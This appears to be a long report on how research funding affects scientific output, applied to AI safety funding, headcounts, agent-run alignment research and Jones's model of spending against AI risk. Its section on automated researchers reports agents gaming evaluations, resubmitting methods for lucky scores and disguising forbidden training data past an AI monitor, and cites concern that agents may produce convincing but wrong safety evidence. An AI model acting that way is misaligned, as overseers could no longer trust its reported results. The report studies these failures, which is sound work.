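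Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found little clear evidence that the extra money had produced more science. The number of biomedical publications from American laboratories grew steadily after 1999, much as it had before. Biology and medicine received a larger share of the country's basic research budget, but their share of its scientific articles did not rise. Freeman and Van Reenen do not rule out a larger benefit, because nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling and counts of articles don't measure quality. They think a slower increase would probably have achieved more.

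The effect on careers is clearer. Graduate students and postdocs (PhD researchers on temporary contracts) do most of the hands-on work in American biomedical laboratories. While the NIH budget was doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs, but the number of principal investigators, the senior scientists who lead projects, barely changed. When growth stopped, more young researchers had to compete for about the same number of independent positions, or fewer. NIH also cut the number of principal investigators in its own laboratories by 9%.

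Some of the problem began before the doubling. The average age at which scientists won their first standard NIH grant rose from 35 in 1970 to almost 43 in 2005. The extra money neither caused nor reversed that trend.

The table shows what happened to applications for new NIH grants.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
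| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate of first submissions | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Applications to NIH rose by 18% after 2003 even though it made a fifth fewer awards. Scientists whose laboratories depend on a grant will write a second proposal if the first is likely to fail. Writing more proposals takes time away from research and from reviewing other people's proposals, and a project that needs a second or third submission may start a year late.

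NSF had a similar experience. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72% and the number of awards by only 13%, partly so that researchers would spend less time on proposals. But the share of proposals it funded fell from 30% to 21%, so researchers wrote more proposals for each award they won.

### Why a sudden stop is harmful

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble using a model that economists apply to investment in machinery. The number of researchers in a field this year is last year's number, minus those who left, plus those who joined. A funder that wants a larger field needs many newcomers while the field is growing, and far fewer once it reaches the desired size.

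Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5% of them leave each year, so 50 newcomers a year keep its size constant. A funder then expands the field by 200 researchers a year for five years, to reach 2,000. The field takes in 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth, but in the sixth it needs only 100 to replace those who leave. Openings fall by about two-thirds although nobody has cut the budget. If the funder then shrinks the field by 5%, there are no openings that year.

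Growing half as fast would make the drop smaller. With 100 extra researchers a year for ten years, the number of newcomers peaks at 195 before falling to 100. It would also be less disruptive, since setting up five laboratories at once is likely to be more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added in a year, the five-year expansion causes twice as much disruption in total as the ten-year one.

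Freeman and Van Reenen recommend choosing a sustainable level of research and moving towards it gradually. They also suggest adding a little to each grant for universities to save and use to support researchers when growth ends. They admit that the evidence is too thin to predict how well this would work. In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, their shorter account of the doubling in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they also accept that a sharp increase is sometimes better than steady growth.

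### The effect of a grant on its recipient

The national totals don't show what an individual grant achieves. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied all applications for NIH's standard research grant from 1980 to 2000. NIH mostly funds applications in order of their scores until the money runs out, so Jacob and Lefgren could compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. They found that a grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years.

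This does not mean that a publication costs $1.7 million, because many unsuccessful applicants find money elsewhere. If unsuccessful applicants raised an average of $1.4 million from other funders, for example, the comparison would measure the effect of only $300,000. Also, when a rejected applicant wins another funder's grant, someone else may go without it, and the comparison leaves out that person's lost research. A grant can therefore add more to the field than to its recipient's own output. The comparison of narrow winners and losers suggested earlier for the Alignment Project would have the same weakness.

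Early grants may affect researchers' careers more than the amount of research they produce. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study, found no significant difference in publications or citations between successful and unsuccessful applicants, but the successful ones later raised much more research money. The study adjusts for recorded differences between applicants instead of focusing on those near the funding cutoff, so unrecorded differences could affect the result. If the result is right, early awards partly determine who receives later ones, which can help a funder trying to establish new people in a field.

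### Public research and private patents

Public research might encourage private research or crowd it out. Comparing grants with patents does not show which happens, because public and private money both go to promising topics. For instance, the success of the leukaemia drug Gleevec may have led both the NIH and drug companies to spend more on the science behind it.

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem by using chance variation in NIH funding. Expert panels rank applications within a branch of science, but separate institutes fund them by disease. An application can therefore go unfunded because its panel received an unusually strong batch.

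Azoulay and colleagues used data from 1980 to 2012 to estimate how funding affects later patents by private companies. They relied on chance differences in how much money research topics received. Suppose researchers studying cell signalling in cancer have five applications close to the funding cutoff, each for $2 million. If each application has an even chance, they can expect $5 million. They win two grants, so their topic receives $1 million less than expected. Researchers studying the physiology of tumours have five such applications and win three, so their topic receives $1 million more than expected.

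An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The count included every patent in the related area of science, even those that cited no NIH-funded work, so the total would not have risen if public research had merely replaced private research. Because patents vary widely in value, the estimate is not enough to judge whether the research was worth its cost.

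Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had paid to study. An evaluation limited to the original disease would have missed them. A funder of AI safety research would likewise have to count uses outside the area it funded, including harmful ones as well as helpful ones.

### Early grants to small firms

The US Department of Energy gives small firms a first award to develop a technology, and winners can then apply for a larger one. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, compared firms that officials ranked just high enough to win with firms that narrowly missed. According to the National Academies, her data covered two of the department's offices, one for energy efficiency and renewable energy and one for fossil fuels.

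Howell found in a 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, that the first award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%. It also increased patents, revenue and the firm's chance of survival. These effects were stronger for firms short of finance, as the entry model would predict. Howell thinks the money itself helped, since she found little sign that investors were treating the award as proof of a firm's quality.

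The larger award did much less, with no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply for it, and she found evidence that the less promising firms were more likely to apply. A funder that starts with small awards and expands them later should therefore check which recipients apply for more money, since the strongest may no longer need it.

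Howell's comparison covers existing firms that had applied. It cannot count firms founded in the hope of winning an award, so it is better evidence on survival than on entry. It also leaves out gains to other firms. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026) reports evidence that the department's awards can encourage complementary innovation elsewhere.

### The cost of changing topic

A government that wants more AI safety research can try to attract scientists from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when NIH offered grants for specific topics. He estimated that even a small change of direction required substantial funding.

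According to the abstract of an earlier draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), NIH would have to quadruple the available funds, at an extra cost of $1 million a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which the draft called "a qualitatively small difference". The published abstract doesn't include this figure, so the estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

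These amounts take account of the chance of losing. On the same basis, the average applicant to the Alignment Project could expect £34,000, which is far too little, by the draft's estimate, to change a scientist's direction even slightly. Many applicants may therefore already have been working on something similar.

Paying scientists to change topics can still be worthwhile. Myers found that more productive scientists tended to pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the additional cost. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), he wrote that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratory's focus, because funders almost always expect new findings. A grant for six months of reading, retraining and small experiments would be one way to fill this gap in AI safety.

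The length of a grant may also influence what newcomers attempt. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants would affect their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not researchers without permanent jobs, more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. People may behave differently with real money, but these answers suggest that the Alignment Project's 24-month limit discourages some of the risky work the project was meant to attract.

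### Scarce researchers and higher pay

If there are few qualified researchers, a larger budget may raise their pay more than it raises the amount of research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data on the pay of scientific staff and found that government research spending raised it significantly, particularly for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. He concluded that conventional estimates of the effectiveness of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high because they ignore this rise in pay.

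For example, suppose a government spends $100 million a year on 500 researchers at $200,000 each. It raises the budget by 10%, to $110 million, and competition for staff raises pay by 3%, to $206,000. The new budget pays for 534 researchers, since:

1.10 / 1.03 ≈ 1.068

Research input therefore rises by about 7% instead of 10%. Of the extra $10 million, $3 million goes to higher pay for the original 500 researchers and $7 million pays for 34 more. Including the raises, each additional researcher costs the government about $294,000. Assuming that research input had risen by the full 10% would overstate the increase by 47%, close to the top of Goolsbee's range.

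Higher pay also affects employers that receive no public money. Postrel, in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, quotes Goolsbee on computer manufacturers, which have to pay electrical engineers more when the government increases demand for them. If charities with fixed budgets employ another 500 researchers in the example, they can afford only 485 at the higher pay, so the field gains about 19 researchers instead of 34.

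The $3 million is a transfer to researchers, so society loses only the extra cost of raising it through taxes. Higher pay should also attract more people in the long run. A government that cannot wait could pay for training as well as research, which would increase the number of candidates and limit the rise in pay. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, raised this choice for science policy in general.

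### Which findings apply to AI safety

The pay effect probably applies to AI safety too, but within a smaller group of workers. Goolsbee studied fields where government was a large enough customer to affect pay across the market. Companies largely set the pay of machine learning engineers, and a public programme costing tens of millions of pounds is too small to change it. The programme must either compete with company salaries or hire people willing to accept less. Universities and charities also recruit from that smaller group, so a rapid increase in grants could still raise pay within it and draw staff away from existing safety teams.

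Higher pay absorbs less of a funding increase when part of the budget goes to computing power. If half of a safety budget pays for computing at an unchanged price, a 3% rise in pay increases total costs by only 1.5%, so a 10% larger budget buys about 8.4% more research input. As with the Alignment Project's computing credits, this helps only teams that have a use for the extra computing power.

Training also takes longer in medicine, where a scientist may spend a decade as a student and postdoc before leading a project. An experienced programmer or physicist can often start useful safety work much sooner, so the field could absorb a sudden increase in money more easily. But it cannot produce experienced supervisors that quickly. The doubling of NIH's budget brought in many more postdocs but hardly any more principal investigators, and a surge in safety funding could do the same.

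Safety researchers who lost their funding afterwards would usually have better prospects than biology postdocs, because AI companies would hire many of them. But those who join capability teams may never return to safety research, and the public money spent on training them would then benefit capability research.

Howell's results apply most directly to start-ups that plan to sell safety tools. Those firms may be short of cash at first but can raise private money once they have a working product. A non-profit studying an unprofitable problem cannot attract venture capital even if its first project succeeds, so a small initial grant is less likely to make it self-supporting.

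NIH grants increased private patents, but there is less reason to expect public safety research to increase private safety research. Drug companies can patent a treatment and charge for it, while an AI developer earns little from a method that mainly protects the public. Azoulay and colleagues also counted patents regardless of how long they took to appear, whereas safety research that takes ten years to produce useful results may come too late to make the next generations of AI systems safer.

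Short deadlines weaken the argument for gradual growth. In the earlier example, the fast expansion provides 8,000 researcher-years in its first five years, compared with 6,500 under the slow one. If safety research is much more valuable before highly capable systems arrive than afterwards, the extra 1,500 researcher-years could easily justify the disruption.

The results of large funding increases in other sciences do not justify an unexpected stop. When UK AISI dropped the Alignment Project's planned second round, rejected teams that had been revising their proposals faced a small version of what happened at NIH after 2003. A government that expands funding quickly should announce in advance how long the money will last and how it will taper off, and should reserve some for good teams whose grants end during the decline.

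## How the AI safety field has grown alongside its funding

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, more than doubled its commitments to the field in 2025 and expects to nearly triple them in 2026. By comparison, the NIH budget took five years to double. Records of who works in AI safety are much poorer than NIH's records of its grants, so it is hard to say how many people the money has brought into the field.

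### Counting the people

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed headcount. McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022.

McAleese listed the safety organisations he could find and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls each final figure an intuitive guess. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 full-time-equivalent staff, including 50 at UK AISI, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind.

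The comparison with 2022 probably exaggerates the growth, because the 2025 lists include organisations that the earlier count missed. The middle column of the table shows the total 2025 staff of organisations on the 2025 lists that were already active in 2022.

| FTEs | 2022, first estimate | 2022, from the 2025 lists | 2025, from the 2025 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | about 300 | 386 | 604 |
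| Non-technical | about 100 | 294 | 489 |

On this basis, technical staff grew by 56% in three years instead of doubling, and non-technical staff grew by 66% instead of fivefold. These figures probably understate the growth, since most of the organisations were presumably smaller in 2022 than in 2025. The actual growth is likely to be between the two sets of estimates.

McAleese's own growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year since 2010, has the same weakness. In his 2025 estimate, he assumed that each organisation had its current staff from the day it was founded, so Google DeepMind counts as 30 FTEs from 2010 onwards. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations started with one person and grew steadily. The 2025 method gives more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 method gives fewer than 50. One reader noticed that the revisions always went upwards and suggested that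 the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that the change of method explains part of the revision.

The counts most likely omit academics, and company staff who work on safety only some of the time. The technical list includes about fifteen university groups, only one of them in China, and leaves out professors who publish on safety but do not belong to a listed group. Only 90 of the 604 FTEs are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. McAleese estimated these numbers from research agendas and publications, and says he may have missed many people. No comparable headcount for 2026 appears to exist.

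### Papers have grown faster than staff

Publication counts include some of these missing people. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how far safety and ethics research deals with race, classified papers accepted at AI conferences and found 34 on AI safety in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences accepted more papers of every kind, but safety's share also rose, from 0.5% to 6.4%. The share on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, so researchers do not seem to have simply relabelled ethics papers as safety papers.

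Safety papers increased 38-fold in five years. Over the same period, technical staff on McAleese's 2025 list rose about fourfold, from 154 to 604, so papers per listed FTE rose from about 0.2 to 2.1. Many of the new papers probably come from people who are not on the list, since researchers are unlikely to have become nearly ten times as productive.

Research on computer science as a whole suggests the same. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) divides credit for each paper equally among its authors and finds that nearly all the growth in papers comes from an increase in the number of authors. People who published in both of the years it compares produced more in the later year, but newcomers averaged fewer papers, so the average per author hardly changed.

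The apparent size of the field also depends on the definition of safety. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses a model to identify safety-related articles and counts about 45,000 between 2018 and 2023. Their number grew by 312% in that period, or about 33% a year, whereas the conference papers roughly doubled every year. Even by this broad definition, safety was only about 2% of AI research. The model sometimes includes articles that are not about safety, so ETO treats its figures as estimates.

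### Funding by source and year

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) has the clearest figures on funding for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in. The table compares these figures with two British public programmes and one company's contribution.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
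|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, commitments | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Alignment Project, funding announced | – | £15m | £12m |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI, if spent evenly | £8m | £17m | £17m |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | – | – | $7.5m (part of the £12m) |

The two British programmes come to about $39 million in 2026, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift. That is 4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit. Companies probably spend far more on their own safety research than they give away. Anthropic estimates that 6% of its research computing goes to safety, but converting that share into a sum of money would require knowing its total spending on research computing.

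Commitments rise faster than spending because a funder counts a multi-year grant in full in the year it commits the money. In 2026, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If both groups spend evenly, these grants add about $138 million to one year's commitments but about $58 million to one year's spending.

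Grants have also become larger. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months across 21 research areas. Awards ranged from credits for using commercial AI models to enough money to start a new organisation, and applicants could begin with a 300-word summary. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, but it set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. It also acknowledged that its list of research areas favoured those its evaluators already knew. Even a generous funder can therefore leave gaps in exploratory research, where a public programme could look for projects.

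In 2026, a single grant of $160 million was four times the size of that call. Coefficient Giving gave it to Resolution, a new non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of UK AISI. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The grant is private, but it resembles a combined scheme because only part of the money is guaranteed.

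Resolution also shows how funding can grow without adding as many researchers. Its founders include two other members of UK AISI's alignment team and four people from Timaeus, a small research non-profit, and more staff from both groups have joined them. If Resolution hired 30 people who already worked on safety and nobody replaced them, McAleese's count would not change. The move also hurts public research, because UK AISI's alignment team was supposed to mentor the Alignment Project's grantees.

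### What else could explain the growth

The field's funding, headcount and number of papers have all increased, but this does not show that funding brought people into the field. The larger budgets may partly result from a larger supply of good researchers, since Coefficient Giving describes its rising totals as a sign that it is finding more opportunities it wants to support.

Progress in AI could have increased both the size of the field and its funding. Coefficient Giving says that rapid gains in capability and the revenue growth of AI companies increased its sense of urgency about AI. The same news could persuade a physicist to take up safety research without any grant. Better models also make new research possible. For example, nobody could test how an AI agent behaves over a long task until agents could complete one.

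Students might also enter the field hoping to work for AI developers, which pay their safety staff from revenue and investment. Training programmes are harder to classify because philanthropists pay for many of them, but only some of their graduates needed that money to enter the field.

McAleese's count also came too early to show the effect of the largest grants, because he made it in 2025, before most of the increase in funding. If technical staff grew by another 21% in 2026, there would be about 730 FTEs, while Coefficient Giving's commitments would have nearly tripled. Grantees will close some of this gap as they hire, but they will also spend some of the money on computing power and higher pay.

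Comparing funded and rejected applicants, as suggested for the Alignment Project, would provide better evidence. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would suit this comparison because newcomers could apply.

### Limits on how quickly the field can use money

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its first awards. Faster decisions help teams that are waiting to hire but leave less time to find faults in a plan, and mistakes waste more money when grants are this large.

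Experienced supervisors are probably scarcer than newcomers. Suppose 150 of the field's 600 technical researchers can supervise others and each can take on two new people a year. The field can then train 300 newcomers a year, however much money funders offer. If it takes on more, the supervision gets worse or the supervisors do less research of their own.

Organisations need managers as well as researchers to expand. Coefficient Giving argues that money today is worth more than money in two years because grantees need time to plan and hire. Making part of a grant depend on hiring, as in Resolution's case, avoids leaving a large sum idle if recruitment goes badly. But it may also encourage a team to hire people it does not need, unless the funder looks at more than the number of staff.

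Pay is another obstacle. Resolution offers salaries well above what non-profits and universities normally pay, but says it won't match the equity that leading AI developers give their staff. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to budget for higher salaries. Universities that rely on public grants often have fixed pay scales, so they could lose researchers to well-funded non-profits as well as to companies. Part of a larger budget then goes to paying the same people more, as in the wage studies of other sciences.

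Computing power is easier to buy quickly than experience. It can also partly replace staff, because AI agents can now carry out some kinds of safety research.

### Safety research by AI agents

Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They built agents that outperformed human researchers on one problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

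A larger study followed in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten known faults to fix in small AI models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated four steps:

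1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and submitted it for scoring.

Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each test:

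share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean across them, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

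In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

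Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Staff at leading AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

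A funder might still be interested because of the cost. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the processors used for training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. For similar money, the agents could test many methods while the researcher proposed one.

In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on simulated conversations designed to provoke the ten faults. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. This comparison covers only the faults that the researchers chose to measure, so the two versions could differ more in overall safety.

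### Work that agents do less well

The agents mostly improved established techniques. Of their methods for reducing a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, an approach based on published work. When Chen and colleagues required more novel methods for two of the faults, scores on the agents' usual tests stayed about the same or improved. In the simulated conversations, however, one novel method did much better and the other did worse. Cheap agents could therefore greatly increase the incremental research that companies already have some reason to do, with less effect on the exploratory research that Trout considers undersupplied.

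The study also depended on having tests to optimise, and some dangerous behaviour may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built one. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but some agents disguised forbidden training data. None of the study's reported best methods came from cheating.

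Problems without a clear test are more worrying. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI paper, argues that agents could produce convincing but wrong evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people overlook. Agents built from the same model may also make the same mistakes.

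Suppose a study has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. Three independent studies would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but three studies run by copies of one agent with the same blind spot could all miss it close to 20% of the time. A government that counted each copy as another researcher would be far too confident in the result.

People may also become the bottleneck when they have to check the agents' work. If a researcher needed two hours to review each of 150 methods, the review would take more than seven working weeks. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this work by using automatic tests and AI monitors, but these would be harder to rely on for checking an explanation of why a system is safe.

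Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the UK AISI paper, are now building Resolution around partly automated research. They have reason to be optimistic about mathematical work in particular, because a proof is a firmer check than a rising test score, though someone must still judge whether the theorem describes a real AI system.

Headcount is becoming a poorer measure of what the field can do, because two teams of ten may differ greatly in how many experiments they can run if only one has a large budget for AI agents. That team would still have no more people who can choose good questions or recognise a misleading answer. Funders would learn more if they recorded spending on computing power separately from experienced researchers' time.

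### Grants that grow in stages

If agents can turn money into useful research, much larger grants might become worthwhile. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, proposes paying for this in stages. Hobbhahn, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, gives an example in which a team receives more only if its results keep improving as it spends more:

| Stage | Total grant | For computing and running agents | For staff and other costs |
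|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the method works | $5m | $3m | $2m |
| Expand it | $14m | $10m | $4m |
| Run it at full scale | $108m | $100m | $8m |

If each researcher costs $400,000 a year, the $8 million in the last stage would pay for at most 20 people for a year, so a headcount would reflect very little of a $108 million grant.

The stages limit what a funder loses on bad ideas. Suppose four teams start, two reach the second stage and one reaches the third. The total cost is $156 million, of which $29 million goes to the three teams that drop out. Promising each of the four teams the full $127 million in advance would cost $508 million. Each team would agree beforehand with the funder on the evidence needed to reach the next stage, perhaps a graph of safety results against money spent. The team would also have to publish its methods.

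Hobbhahn thinks the approach best suits research on monitoring AI systems, where one group of agents can try to misbehave and another can try to catch them. His own organisation is building a monitoring product, so it could benefit from such grants. He expects many projects on the basic concepts of alignment to fail early because he thinks current models are poor at that kind of reasoning. Progress there could also help capability research, and he says teams should be willing to stop if their work helps capability more than safety.

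The main objection is that a team might improve the agreed measure without making AI safer. Hobbhahn accepts this and says a funder should probably end the programme if every measure fails in this way. One reader pointed out that $100 million is a substantial share of the money available for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, so success on the measure would have to mean solving a substantial share of the problem. Another worried that each team would work on its own measure in isolation. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though they tried each arrangement only once.

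The conditions on Resolution's grant are easier to check, because a funder can verify hiring and computing needs without measuring safety. But they don't measure the quality of the research. A government offering staged grants could ask outside experts to review the findings before each increase and to test the methods on problems the team had not seen. This would take time from experienced researchers, who are already scarce, so it makes sense only for the largest grants.

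## How much public support would be worthwhile

The $108 million grant in Hobbhahn's plan would be small compared with the budgets that some economists think AI risk could justify. The most direct estimate comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), in which the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what society should pay to lower the chance that advanced AI kills everyone.

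### The value of reducing a risk of death

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This figure, which economists call the value of a statistical life, reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

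By the same reasoning, removing a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP.

This calculation counts only people alive today. It also gives the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, whereas real spending might remove only part of it.

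### Jones's model

Jones therefore adds a formula for how spending lowers the risk, which can be written as:

risk = *δ*₀ × [1 − *φ* + *φ*(1 − *ξ*)^*z*]

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, and *φ* is the share of it that spending could remove. Spending one year's GDP would eliminate a share *ξ* of that removable part, and *z* is total spending in years of GDP. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1%, and *φ* and *ξ* are both one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second lowers it to 0.625%.

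Jones assumes that the danger arrives once, after ten years, and that until then people give up some consumption each year to improve their chance of surviving it. He values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at 180 years of average consumption. He reduces this to about 122 years because the person will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because people value the future somewhat less than the present.

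| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The baseline figure is four times what the US government spends on defence, as Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, points out.

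Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2% and periods from 5 to 20 years. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly those in which the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, the best amount would fall to zero if spending were five times less effective.

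### A problem with the totals

These totals look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million per life, so people would pay about four times what they gained.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts ten years of spending as if people paid for only one. The table shows the effect of counting all ten, with every other assumption unchanged. The corrected figures are recalculations from the published equations, not findings from the literature. Jones may have an answer to them.

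| Risk without spending | Jones's equation | With ten years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

After the correction, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the best amount to spend would be zero in about 85% of the random runs instead of 33%.

A rule from information security supports a lower total. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The same limit applies to Jones's formula for risk. In the baseline, the removable risk amounts to an expected loss of 0.61 years of GDP, so spending should not exceed about 0.22 years of GDP, or 2.2% of GDP a year over a decade, however effective it is.

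Jones's more cautious conclusion, that at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, may still be right. With the cost counted in full, the best amount to spend is 1% of GDP if the risk is about 2.6%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But those answers are opinions about something that has never happened. To justify spending 1% of GDP, a government that put the risk at 1% would need to believe that the spending was much more effective than in the baseline.

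### What the first billion dollars might achieve

Nobody has measured how much safety spending lowers the risk. Jones's formula also makes the effect of the first billion dollars depend on the effect of spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion. In the baseline, spending $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million. That spending costs each of 340 million Americans about $3, so it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 3.4 million to be worth the money.

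The first billion dollars could achieve much more than that if funders start with the most promising projects. Jones allows for this in a rougher estimate, which assumes that each 1% increase in spending cuts the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, so the earliest spending does the most good. This gives spending of 1.8% of GDP, or 0.18% (about $56 billion a year) if ten years of cost are counted. The baseline model gives zero for the same 1% risk, so the estimate depends heavily on what the first projects achieve.

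In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. Ten years of this spending would cost each American about $2,900, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points, from 1% to 0.97%. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026 are about 1% of that annual amount.

Much of the $100 billion would have to go to things other than research. At Hobbhahn's figure of $400,000 a year per researcher, it would pay for 250,000 people, but McAleese counted about 1,100 in the whole field in 2025. Jones's slides also mention slowing AI development and concentrating on narrower systems, such as ones for medical research. The main cost of a slowdown would be lost output, as it was with lockdowns. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, suggests the money could also pay for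 computing power and for diplomats to negotiate treaties.

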